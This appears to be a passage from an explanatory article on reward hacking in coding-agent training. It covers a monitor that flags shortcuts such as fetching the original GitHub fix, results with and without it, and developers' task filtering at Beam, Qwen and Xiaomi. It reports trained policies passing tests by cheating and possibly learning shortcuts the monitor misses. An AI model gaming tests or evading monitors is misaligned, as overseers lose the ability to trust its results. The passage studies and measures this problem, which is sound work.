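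The team therefore added a monitor that checks the commands, network requests and edits in each attempt against a list of patterns, such as opening the original repair on GitHub, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent looks for new shortcuts in a sample of recent attempts, mainly those that passed or that set off the monitor. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the list.

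The table compares policies trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor found a suspicious pattern | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

Without the monitor, the share of attempts that passed honestly fell sharply late in training, although the ordinary pass rate could still rise. A developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

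The improvement may be smaller than the table suggests, because the team used the same monitor to train the policy and to measure the result. A policy that learned a shortcut missing from the list would count as honest, so some of the rise in unflagged passes could come from shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. The rise is still hard to explain by concealment alone, because the total pass rate, flagged and unflagged, fell from 68.8% to 61.1% while unflagged passes grew by half.

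After every round of experiments, Beam's developers examined whether successes and failures came from faults in the tasks. When the policy had found a new way to cheat on a task, they removed the task instead of penalising the attempt, which shrank the pool. They found that public environments needed extensive filtering before they were useful for a strong model, and that tasks from outside vendors were good but expensive, so they built their own pipelines.

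The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines a high-quality task as one with no noise in its reward. For a set of nearly a million tasks, this is better read as an aim, since a fault rate of one in a thousand would leave about a thousand faulty tasks. A task can be removed after an exploit only if someone notices the exploit, so the faults most likely to survive are those whose exploits look like honest work.

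The Qwen team gives the precision of its filter and the rate of flagged behaviour, Xiaomi's researchers describe their checks and the number of tasks that passed, and Beam's developers describe a standard and a routine for removing tasks. None of these disclosures gives the share of rewarded outputs that were wrong in the final training run, which an outsider would need to judge whether the checks were sufficient.

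A developer could estimate that share by reading a random sample of rewarded outputs. Reading 300 of them at half an hour each would take one person 150 hours, or about a month, and would give the share to within about six percentage points. The reader would need a way to settle doubtful cases, which were common among the rewarded patches from the cleaned SWE-Gym tasks.
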